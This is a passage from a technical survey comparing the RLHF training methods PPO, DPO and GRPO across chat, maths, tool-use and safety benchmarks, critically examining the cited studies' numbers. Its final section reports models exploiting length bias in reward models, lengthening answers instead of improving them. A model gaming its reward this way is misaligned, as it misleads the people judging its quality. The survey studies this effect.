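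*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, with more than 3,500 training runs. The team, mostly from Google Research, trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on two tasks, Reddit post summarization and HH-RLHF. Each summarization run used either a reward model trained on human preferences or a rule that combined ROUGE word overlap with a length penalty. The HH-RLHF runs used only a reward model. In each of these three settings, every algorithm had the same starting model and the same reward.

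The abstract lists GRPO, DPO, REINFORCE, IPO and best-of-N cloning as the leading methods, but not PPO. REINFORCE is the simple on-policy method behind RLOO. IPO is a version of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between two answers instead of widening it without limit. In best-of-N cloning, the policy generates several answers and is trained to imitate the one with the highest score. GRPO's place in this group is less certain than DPO's, because the paper's conclusion omits GRPO from its list of leaders.

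This benchmark uses online DPO, so its strong result suggests that DPO's loss can compete with GRPO's when both train on newly generated answers. The result provides no evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset.

The evaluation can separate good algorithms from poor ones, but it can hardly rank the five in the leading group. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged each trained model against the starting model on 200 prompts, and the researchers put this judge's accuracy at 70%. If its errors are random, a model that truly wins 80% of comparisons would appear to win 62%, and one that truly wins 70% would appear to win 58%. A real gap of ten points shrinks to four, while the standard error of each measured win rate is about 3.4 points.

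Every algorithm received the same tuning budget, which covered three values for each of three hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one setting specific to the algorithm. The same budget can still put some algorithms at a disadvantage. PPO needed advantage normalisation and a larger batch to do well in the programming tests by Xu and colleagues, and a search this narrow could easily miss such improvements. The best learning rate was also the lowest in the planned search for DPO in all three settings and for PPO in two of them, so even lower rates might have worked better.

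Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO constrains the policy too much by limiting both the size of each update and the distance from the starting model. But the original GRPO has the same two constraints. A more obvious difference is that PPO uses a critic and GRPO does not, although the benchmark did not test the critic's effect separately.

### One reward model for chat

Bhaskar and colleagues compare PPO and GRPO under more closely matched conditions. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with the instruct versions, which the developers had already trained to follow instructions. They first trained all four models on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained each model with each algorithm twice, once to write out its reasoning before answering and once to answer directly. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks of chat, creative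 writing, instruction following and knowledge.

| Starting model | Reasons first | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 36.2 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
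| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 32.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |

GRPO beat PPO in seven of the eight rows, and its average lead across all eight was 1.6 points. PPO beat DPO in every row, by an average of 3.6 points.

The PPO and GRPO runs differed mainly in how they calculated advantages. Both used the same software, eight answers per prompt, about 120 updates and the same KL penalty weight. DPO also had eight scored answers per prompt, but the team sampled them once, from the starting model, so they became less typical of the policy's output as training went on. The constraint also differed in strength, since DPO used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the other two used a KL weight of 0.001. DPO's lower scores therefore have several possible causes besides its loss, and the researchers note that they did not tune the hyperparameters extensively.

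GRPO's lead over PPO came mostly from the three chat benchmarks. When the models reasoned before answering, GRPO had the higher chat average and PPO was better at creative writing for all four starting models. For Llama-3.1-8B, PPO was ahead on every benchmark outside chat. GRPO's 16.4-point lead on WildBench, a set of real user requests, accounted for 2.3 points of its 3.1-point overall lead. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100 and the others from 0 to 100, so WildBench has extra weight in the average. The training prompts were also chat requests, so GRPO may have fitted the training task more closely without becoming better in general.

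The gaps were much wider when the team skipped the Gemini answers and trained the base models directly. These are the scores with reasoning:

| Base model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |

Only GRPO did well with both models. DPO barely improved Llama, and PPO left Qwen slightly worse than before training. The runs without reasoning showed the same pattern, so PPO's failure with Qwen probably wasn't due to a single unlucky run. A weak starting model can't fully explain the failure either, because PPO succeeded with Llama, which started lower.

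### GRPO and DPO at different model sizes

Li compared algorithms in about 240 runs, using instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 at four sizes and one task, GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. DPO and the other preference methods trained on the model's own answers, collected in advance, while supervised fine-tuning trained on reference solutions. GRPO sampled four new answers to each question during training and had no KL penalty.

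The table includes two more methods related to DPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. A dash marks a run Li did not report.

| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
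| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K. The three GRPO runs scored between 57.5% and 58.6% and the three DPO runs between 48.2% and 49.6%, so chance variation between runs cannot explain the gap. The gap nearly vanished on other benchmarks. GRPO also used more compute, taking 84 minutes on two GPUs, while DPO took 20 minutes on one.

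With the smallest model, GRPO trained for three hours and ended 1.5 points behind DPO, which trained for four minutes. Li thinks GRPO needs a model that already finds enough correct solutions to learn from. A simple calculation supports this. If the smallest model solved every question 19.6% of the time, about 42% of groups of four answers would have equal rewards and provide no learning signal. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 31.2%, the share would be about 23%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true shares were probably higher for both models.

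At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last to first and supervised fine-tuning from first to last, so results from small models may not predict which offline method will do best in a larger one. GRPO has no score at this size because it needed two GPUs per run, so how it would compare is unknown. PPO is missing from the main comparison at every size, although Li's software includes it.

The choice of GRPO's loss had a larger effect than the choice between GRPO and DPO. The GRPO in the table is a token-level version, which Li calls SGRPO. Two sentence-level versions, GSPO and CISPO, treat a whole answer as the unit of the loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, GSPO reached only 39.6% and CISPO fell to 5.2%, far below the starting model. Li takes this as evidence that finer credit assignment helps. But CISPO clipped between 73% and 85% of its ratios, and its KL divergence stopped being a valid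 number, which looks more like a faulty setting or a bug than a fair test of the loss. The GSPO and CISPO scores also come from a checkpoint after one of the three passes over the data.

Changes to DPO's loss seemed to matter less. Li trained 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, including the original, with five runs each. None was significantly better than the original, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss is worth about one point, but the test was too weak to support that estimate. The best version, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, yet its 4.1-point lead was not significant (p = 0.013, against a threshold of 0.0026 after correcting for 19 comparisons). Five runs per version could evidently miss a gain of several points. Each version also used its published default settings, so the experiment does not show how well the versions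 could do after tuning.

### Repeated runs and answer format

Many of those repeated runs were duplicates. Researchers repeat a run with different seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, to see how much the result varies by chance, but Li found that the training software ignored the seed when ordering the examples. Twelve of the 20 DPO versions finished with identical losses for all five seeds. The paper still reports some variation in accuracy for every version, and it does not explain how identical runs could produce it when the test involved no random sampling.

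After fixing the bug, Li reran the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. DPO fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in the seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO at that size is based on effectively one run of each. That lead is about half the difference between the two DPO runs at 3 billion.

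Another problem is that the accuracies in the table count a solution as correct only if it gives the final number in the expected format. The 3-billion starting model scored 10.7% under this strict rule but 62.9% when the scorer accepted other formats. All the training lowered this flexible score, to 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO appear to be improvements under the strict rule because they taught the model to use the expected format more often.

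Format also affects the reversal at 7 billion:

| Method | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

Under flexible scoring, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. Flexible scoring also makes errors. It marked some of SimPO's correctly formatted answers as wrong, possibly because the model wrote other numbers after the answer. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO and DPO are less than a point apart and supervised fine-tuning is still last. The evidence that supervised fine-tuning is the worst method at this size is therefore stronger than the evidence that SimPO is the best.

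Li does not report a flexible score for GRPO. For the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, the two scores differ by at most 1.4 points, so the choice of scorer would not change DPO's result much. But part of GRPO's lead could have come from learning the format through the reward, and the size of that part can't be determined from the published numbers.

### PPO against GRPO

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in *AgentArk*, using a reward for reasoning steps. Their method trains one model to imitate the reasoning of several models that debate a problem. A process reward model learns from the debates to score each step, and its combined score for a solution is the reward. They froze this reward model, trained the policy with each algorithm on each of four training sets, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

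PPO was ahead in six of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points, and its average lead was 0.3. Even without any variation between training runs, the standard error of a single score on GSM8K's test set would be about 1.4 points, so the two methods are effectively tied.

The paper's description makes the tie less informative. One appendix attributes PPO's small lead to its critic's steadier baseline. Another claims that GRPO was more stable and more accurate, which contradicts the reported scores. The second appendix also defines PPO's advantage with GRPO's formula, which subtracts the mean score of the sampled answers to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. If the code followed this formula, the experiment compared two nearly identical algorithms, so a tie is unsurprising.

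*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in a test of tool use. The model has to turn a request into a function call, with the values in the user's language. If a Spanish speaker asks for "pan sin gluten", the call should contain those words, but models often write "gluten-free bread". The team, at Amazon, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Spanish requests and measured how often the whole call was correct.

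With one reward and the best checkpoint for each algorithm, the paper's main comparison gives GRPO 66.9% and PPO 58.4%. Other tables in the same paper disagree:

| Comparison in the paper | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, best checkpoints | 66.9% | 58.4% |
| Test of token weights, best checkpoints | 55.3% | 45.4% |
| Analysis of training stability | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Fixed training budget, more familiar functions | 51.5% | 48.4% |
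| Fixed training budget, less familiar functions | 42.7% | 37.8% |

The first three rows appear to describe the same settings, but GRPO leads by 8.5 and 9.9 points in the first two and trails by 3.1 in the third. The score of 66.9% appears only in the main comparison, while several other tables list GRPO's best checkpoint at 55.3%. In the fixed-budget results, which are more consistent, GRPO led PPO by 3.1 and 4.9 points, and by 4.3 and 4.0 when both followed a round of supervised fine-tuning. A lead of three to five points is therefore a more cautious estimate than 8.5, but it is still imprecise because the benchmark has only 832 conversation turns for training and testing combined.

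Supervised fine-tuning on the correct calls reached 67.4% on this task at its best checkpoint, higher than any score for PPO or GRPO. It had the advantage of seeing the correct call for each training request, whereas PPO and GRPO received only scores for their own attempts.

### Why the ordering may depend on the reward

PPO and GRPO can compute different advantages from the same tool-use rewards. The reward is −1 if the model makes no call, 0.5 if it picks the right function but omits an argument, and between 1 and 2.5 if the structure is correct, depending on the language of the values. Suppose the policy writes two answers to each of two requests. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from each reward and, as Chauhan and colleagues describe, normalises the results over the whole batch. GRPO normalises the rewards of the two answers to each request separately.

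| Answer | Reward | PPO, critic cannot tell the requests apart | PPO, accurate critic | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1: correct call, values in Spanish | 2.5 | +1.4 | +1 | +1 |
| Request 1: correct call, values in English | 1.0 | +0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Request 2: right function, missing argument | 0.5 | −0.2 | +1 | +1 |
| Request 2: no call | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1 | −1 |

PPO and GRPO agree when the critic is accurate. If the critic predicts the same value for both requests, PPO slightly reinforces the English values, because request 1 is easier and even its worse answer scores above the batch average. It also penalises the better answer to request 2. These errors cancel out over many batches, but 120 updates, as in the chat run, may be too few. GRPO should therefore outperform PPO most when rewards vary widely between prompts and the critic has little time to learn the differences, and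 the two should perform similarly otherwise.

Ties have the opposite effect, because only PPO can learn from a prompt whose answers all receive the same score. Coarse rewards produce more ties. Chauhan and colleagues trained GRPO with three rewards of increasing detail. The coarsest reward distinguished only perfect calls, calls whose only error was the language, and everything else.

| Reward | Whole call correct | Values in the right language |
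|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 43.3% | 61.3% |
| Six levels | 51.0% | 72.2% |
| Average over the arguments | 55.3% | 74.0% |

GRPO's accuracy rose by 12 points without any change to the algorithm, whereas PPO and GRPO were never more than 9.9 points apart in the five comparisons above. The researchers argue that sparse rewards hurt PPO more because PPO normalises over different prompts. But sparse rewards could hurt GRPO more, because answers to the same prompt can tie. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger would depend on whether scores differ mainly between prompts or between answers to the same prompt. The paper doesn't show which is larger, because it reports no PPO scores for the two coarser rewards.

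The team also tripled the reward weight on argument values to concentrate the reward on the tokens that matter. GRPO's score went from 55.3% to 55.9%, but PPO's fell from 45.4% to 25.9%. This fits the view that PPO is more sensitive than GRPO to uneven rewards. The 45.4% is one of the disputed scores, but the alternative of 58.4% would make PPO's fall larger.

The chat and AgentArk results are compatible with this account but do not test it, because the two studies differ in models, tasks and tuning as well as rewards. Spangher and colleagues came closest to changing only the reward, since they trained on the same summarisation task with a reward model and with a rule. They name one leading group for all their settings, which gives no sign of a reversal. But they used the judge only for models trained with a reward model, so the ranking for the rule depends on the reward itself and on ROUGE,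 which is already part of that reward.

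## How much of the difference comes from training on fresh answers?

In chat and mathematics, most of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO or GRPO closes when DPO also trains on fresh answers, but in competitive programming most of it remains. In one safety experiment, fresh answers made DPO as safe as PPO, but it was still much less helpful than PPO.

Online and iterative DPO let researchers separate the effect of the loss from the effect of where the answers come from. Offline and online DPO differ only in the source of the answers, so comparing them isolates that effect. Comparing online DPO with GRPO mainly tests the loss. PPO on a fixed set of answers is hard to test because PPO's loss is designed for answers that the policy wrote recently.

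### One loss, two sources of answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports the most detailed test of the first change. The main experiments all used IPO, the fixed-margin version of DPO. The training data came from four sets of preference pairs: summaries of Reddit posts, Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness.

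For each dataset, an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model was trained to stand in for human judges, and it relabelled all the answer pairs. The 770-million-parameter offline policy trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, learned from the same pairs and then labelled new pairs as the policy wrote them. The online policy therefore had no extra information about the golden model's preferences, and its labels were less accurate because the smaller preference model made mistakes.

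The team plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model to see whether one method gets more quality out of the same amount of change or simply changes the model more. To measure the win rate, the golden model compared each policy's answers on 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed policy that had trained online on the golden model's labels. The offline results pooled runs with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online results used a single setting that earlier work had tuned for summarisation.

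At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Since the loss was the same, the advantage must come from the source of the answers. But all the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment does not show how the policies compare on new prompts.

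### Why do fresh answers help?

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training wins simply through wider coverage, since an online run produces many more answers than a fixed dataset contains. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them, so it saw the same answers and labels as the online policy but in random order. It did little better than the policy trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply once the order was random enough.

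An example shows why order could matter. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" with "102" half the time, "About 100" 30% of the time and "112" 20% of the time. Training with DPO on a pair that prefers "102" to "About 100" makes "About 100" less likely, but some of the lost probability can go to "112". Once "About 100" has fallen to 0.1%, more training on that pair can shift at most another 0.1% to other answers. The useful pair is now one that rejects "112", and a model that trains on its own answers will soon produce one. In a shuffled dataset, the same pair may come too early or too late. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but its results fit it.

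Better answers were not enough either. The team had the final online policies, which had very high win rates, write both answers in every pair, and the golden model labelled the pairs. An offline policy trained on this data improved slightly on the starting model, but its win rate stayed low. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model generally gave better results than pairs written entirely by more advanced policies, even when the latter clearly contrasted an early checkpoint with a late one. Pairs that include an answer from the starting model are on-policy at the start of training, so the first updates work much as they do in an online run.

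Online training's advantage did not depend entirely on comparing answers. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better answer in each pair, the online policies still led, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, training on the shuffled pairs nearly matched the online run, so coverage explained much more of the gap than it did with IPO. This is consistent with the arithmetic example, since imitation never pushes down an answer the model has already stopped writing.

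When the team repeated the IPO experiments with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed but did not close. Offline training on the shuffled pairs caught up considerably on two of three datasets, but training on the original pairs caught up much more slowly. These models were small by later standards, and the team said state-of-the-art models might behave differently.

### Better at judging, worse at writing

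A policy can also be used to judge two answers, by checking which one it gives the higher implicit reward. In the same study, the offline policies picked the better answer in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs. The online policies did so less than half the time, yet they wrote better answers. Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy on the pairs had almost no relationship with win rate, so improving a policy's accuracy is unlikely to improve its answers much.

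A policy can have one skill without the other because offline training can teach it to rank a pair correctly while making both answers less likely, the DPO failure described earlier. In every run, the dataset's chosen answers became less likely than under the starting model, and their likelihood fell most in the offline runs. An online policy has no fixed set of pairs to learn, because the answers change as it trains. But it trains only on answers it currently tends to write, so each update directly affects its output.

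The separate preference models predicted preferences more accurately than the policies did, with 70–90% accuracy on their training pairs. This may explain part of the online advantage, since their predictions guided the online runs. The preference models became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. No policy, online or offline, ranked its own answers significantly better than chance. An optimal policy would, so all of these policies were probably far from the theoretical optimum.

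### When fresh answers make little difference

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separate on-policy sampling from the "negative gradient", two features that earlier comparisons often mixed. A negative gradient means that training actively lowers the probability of bad answers. PPO and GRPO have both features, offline DPO has only the negative gradient, and fine-tuning on chosen answers has neither.

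They controlled where the best answers lay by training language models to produce answers of a certain length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best answers. In another, the target was the average length in the dataset, which the starting model already favoured. They trained PPO on batches of 64 to 256 sampled answers, with 64 answers per update. In the larger batches, some answers were therefore out of date because the model had been updated since they were sampled.

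When the target was far from the starting model's usual answers, fresher batches gave faster progress and better results. The advantage grew when the team also cut 95% of the dataset's answers short, so the data no longer resembled the starting model's output. When the target was the average length, freshness made almost no difference. Similarly, the negative gradient helped only when the target was far away, which is when DPO beat fine-tuning on just the chosen answers.

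The two features also worked well together. On tasks with distant targets, DPO on fresh answers learned faster and reached a better result than both offline DPO and PPO. The researchers suggest that sampling produces the relevant answers and DPO's contrast between them gives a stronger, less noisy signal than PPO's update. They add that online DPO may not always beat PPO. Their evidence for the combination comes only from artificial tasks. In separate tests with a simulated human judge, fresher answers also helped two other on-policy methods.

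DPO made chosen answers less likely in only some of these experiments. It lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected answers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model but raised the probability of chosen answers in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity and to UltraFeedback, which often pairs answers from models of very different ability.

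### Safety improves but helpfulness does not

Xu and colleagues used iterative DPO on SafeRLHF, the dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They combined the two labels into one preference by choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer answer otherwise. The first starting model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The second was that model fine-tuned further on SafeRLHF's safe answers.

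In the iterative runs, the second starting model wrote new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. In each later round, the latest policy wrote the answers and served as the reference model. The helpfulness scores below come from the dataset's official evaluation model and are relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Training | Starting model | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
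|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alpaca | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| Offline DPO | Alpaca | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| Offline DPO | Alpaca + safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | Alpaca + safe answers | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | Alpaca + safe answers | −3.27 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | Alpaca + safe answers | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | Alpaca | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO | Alpaca + safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

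DPO's safety rate rose by 16.4 points when training started from a model that already wrote answers like those in the dataset. PPO's safety rate was almost the same from either starting point. The DPO result supports the finding by Tang and colleagues that offline data should resemble the starting model's own answers.

Two rounds of new pairs brought DPO up to PPO's level of safety, but fresh answers may not account for the whole gain, because the new pairs also had different labels, which came from a reward model. Removing some of the original pairs had a similar effect without any new answers. When Xu and colleagues dropped the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, offline DPO reached 80.8% safety and a helpfulness score of 2.46. Also dropping the pairs in which both were safe raised safety to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to −2.86, since the model could then learn only the difference between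 safe and unsafe answers.

Iterative DPO's low helpfulness is harder to explain. If the reward model followed the same rule as the original labels, it should have started to favour helpfulness once nearly all answers were safe. Yet the helpfulness score rose by only 0.3 between the second and fourth rounds. The same gap appeared with the original Llama 7B, where iterative DPO scored −2.79 and PPO 0.66, so it was not specific to one model. The cause could be DPO's loss, its training pairs or the small number of rounds, and the experiment does not separate them.

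### How fresh do the answers need to be?

The most direct comparison of GRPO with DPO trained on fresh answers is Meta's *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. For mathematics, a program checked the final result, and DPO trained on one correct and one wrong answer chosen at random. For chat, a reward model scored the answers to real user requests, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

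A copy of the model generated the answers, and the team varied how often they updated the copy with the policy's latest parameters. Offline DPO never updated it, online DPO and GRPO updated it after every training step, and semi-online DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The first three result columns show accuracy on mathematics, and the last two show scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o). A dash means the team did not report that setting for that task.

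| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
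| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on every benchmark, by 3 to 5 points in mathematics and by 12 and 30 points on the two chat benchmarks. When both DPO and GRPO trained on fresh answers, their mathematics scores were within a point. In chat, DPO led by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO led by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. When each chat benchmark was scored by the other's judge, online DPO led on both.

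In mathematics, answers up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones. This agrees with the shuffling experiment, where a slight change in order did no harm. Chat was more sensitive to delay. Updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use, and updating every 10 steps captured less than half of online DPO's gain over offline DPO on Arena-Hard. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps amounted to about three passes over them. Where some delay is harmless, it saves time because many machines can write answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

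The team also tested whether DPO does worse because it discards most of the model's answers. They paired every correct maths answer with every wrong one and averaged the DPO losses. This made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to the DPO loss. With fresh answers and a reliable check, the choice of loss had little effect on how much the model learned.

These results don't separate the effect of fresher answers from the effect of more answers. The chat runs lasted 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes over the prompts. Offline DPO trained on answers from the starting model throughout, while online DPO trained on new ones in every pass. The shuffling experiment suggests that timing matters as well as quantity, but it used a different loss and much smaller models.

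### Evidence from 2026

Li ranks the choice between online and offline training as far more important than the choice of loss. This agrees with the earlier studies, but Li bases the ranking on the gap between GRPO and offline DPO, which also differ in their loss. Separating the two effects would require running online DPO on the same problems.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) provides a cleaner test, though outside language modelling. It applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, and gave the offline and online versions the same number of scored predictions. With 100 scores, the versions performed about equally. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average TM-score of 0.708, where 1 means a perfect match with the target structure. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many scores it had. The number of scores alone therefore cannot explain the online advantage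 in this experiment, which covered a single protein and five random seeds.

Training on fresh answers does not always give better results. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares GRPO with a version of DPO that learns from groups of answers written in advance by the starting model. Each method was used to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to interpret searches for games. The two methods performed similarly with a single reward for the search results. GRPO became unstable when the reward combined several goals, so the offline method was the safer choice. The published comparison omits the unstable runs, so readers cannot judge how large the problem was.

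### How much of the gap remains?

The studies by Xu and by Meta's team include offline DPO, DPO on fresh answers, and either PPO or GRPO. The table shows how far each form of DPO trailed PPO or GRPO, with negative numbers where DPO was ahead. In the SafeRLHF rows, all three methods start from the model with extra fine-tuning. The CodeContests row comes from the programming test described earlier.

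| Measure | On-policy method | Offline DPO's gap | Gap with fresh answers | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | GRPO | 4.4 | −0.6 | None |
| NuminaMath | GRPO | 2.4 | −0.8 | None |
| AlpacaEval 2 | GRPO | 22.0 | −7.9 | None |
| SafeRLHF, safety | PPO | 27.8 | −0.3 | None |
| AMC23 | GRPO | 4.8 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Arena-Hard | GRPO | 16.1 | 3.9 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF, reward score | PPO | 0.107 | 0.040 | 37% |
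| CodeContests | PPO | 22.4 | 19.2 | 86% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | PPO | 6.09 | 7.43 | All |

In the chat and mathematics rows, between 0% and 37% of the gap remains. These percentages are rough, especially for AMC23, where the reported error on each score is about five points. In 100 comparisons on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO 36 times and iterative DPO 28 times, with 36 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in five. The Google benchmark of seventeen algorithms, described earlier, is consistent with these results.

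PPO seems to keep more of its lead over DPO than GRPO, but the two comparisons used different forms of DPO. Xu and colleagues collected new answers in a few large rounds, while Meta's team updated the model that wrote the answers at least every 100 steps. Some of PPO's remaining lead on HH-RLHF could therefore come from training on fresher answers than DPO did.

The programming result may be largely due to how Xu and colleagues built the pairs, since on APPS even iterative DPO trained partly on programs from the dataset. When every attempt at a maths problem failed, Meta's team skipped it for that step. Doing the same in programming would have avoided using the dataset's programs, but DPO would then have learned nothing from the hardest problems until the model solved them itself.

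## Do the three change answer length in different ways?

PPO, DPO and GRPO can all make a model's answers longer, but for different reasons. With PPO, the usual cause is a reward model that gives long answers higher scores. With DPO, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with length. GRPO's original loss divides by the length of each answer, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. A longer answer may be a better one, but a model that changes the length of its answers instead of their quality is exploiting length.

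### PPO: a reward model that favours length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B with PPO on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains answers to general questions, labelled by people. Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes on StackExchange. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was prompted to write a better reply and a worse one.

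PPO made answers longer on all three datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each bin. The rest of the reward gain came from a shift towards longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
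| Correlation of the reward model's score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. Length appears to account for less of the gain on Stack, but this may be partly because answers there were already near the length limit.

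The annotators favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models gave similar scores to both answers in most training pairs. When the models confidently predicted the correct preference, the longer answer was usually the preferred one. Most of their confident mistakes came from scoring the longer answer higher when the shorter one was preferred.

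The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Language models compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. Each cell shows the win rate, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
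| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

PPO with a reward based only on length did about as well as PPO with a reward model trained on thousands of judgements. Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight ordinary answers was longer than the answers from length-only PPO but won less often. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty explains this. Repetitive padding would move the policy far from the reference model, so the penalty may push the policy to add more description instead.

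Changes to PPO itself reduced the growth in answer length but did not stop it. The team tried a KL penalty three times as strong, a length penalty, and leaving long answers out of the updates. Some of these runs failed to learn, and in the rest the answers were still longer than the starting model's.

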